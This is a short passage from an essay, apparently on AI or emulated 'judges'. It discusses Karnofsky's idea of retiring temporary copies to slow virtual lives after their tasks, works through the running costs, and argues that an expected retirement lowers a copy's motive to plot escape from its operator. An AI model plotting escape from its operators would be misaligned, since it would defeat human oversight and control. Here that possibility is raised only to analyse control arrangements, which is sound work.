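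Karnofsky describes a gentler arrangement in which temporary copies finish their task and then retire to a pleasant virtual life at low speed. If running costs are proportional to speed, 5,200 retired judges living at human speed would cost about as much as five working judges at 1,000 times that speed. At a thousandth of human speed, all 5,200 would cost about half a per cent as much as one working judge. They would keep drifting in retirement, but they would have no authority over the court. A judge who expects to retire on Sunday also has less reason to plot an escape. She would have to trust the operator to keep his promise, though, since none of her predecessors could come back to tell her if he had.
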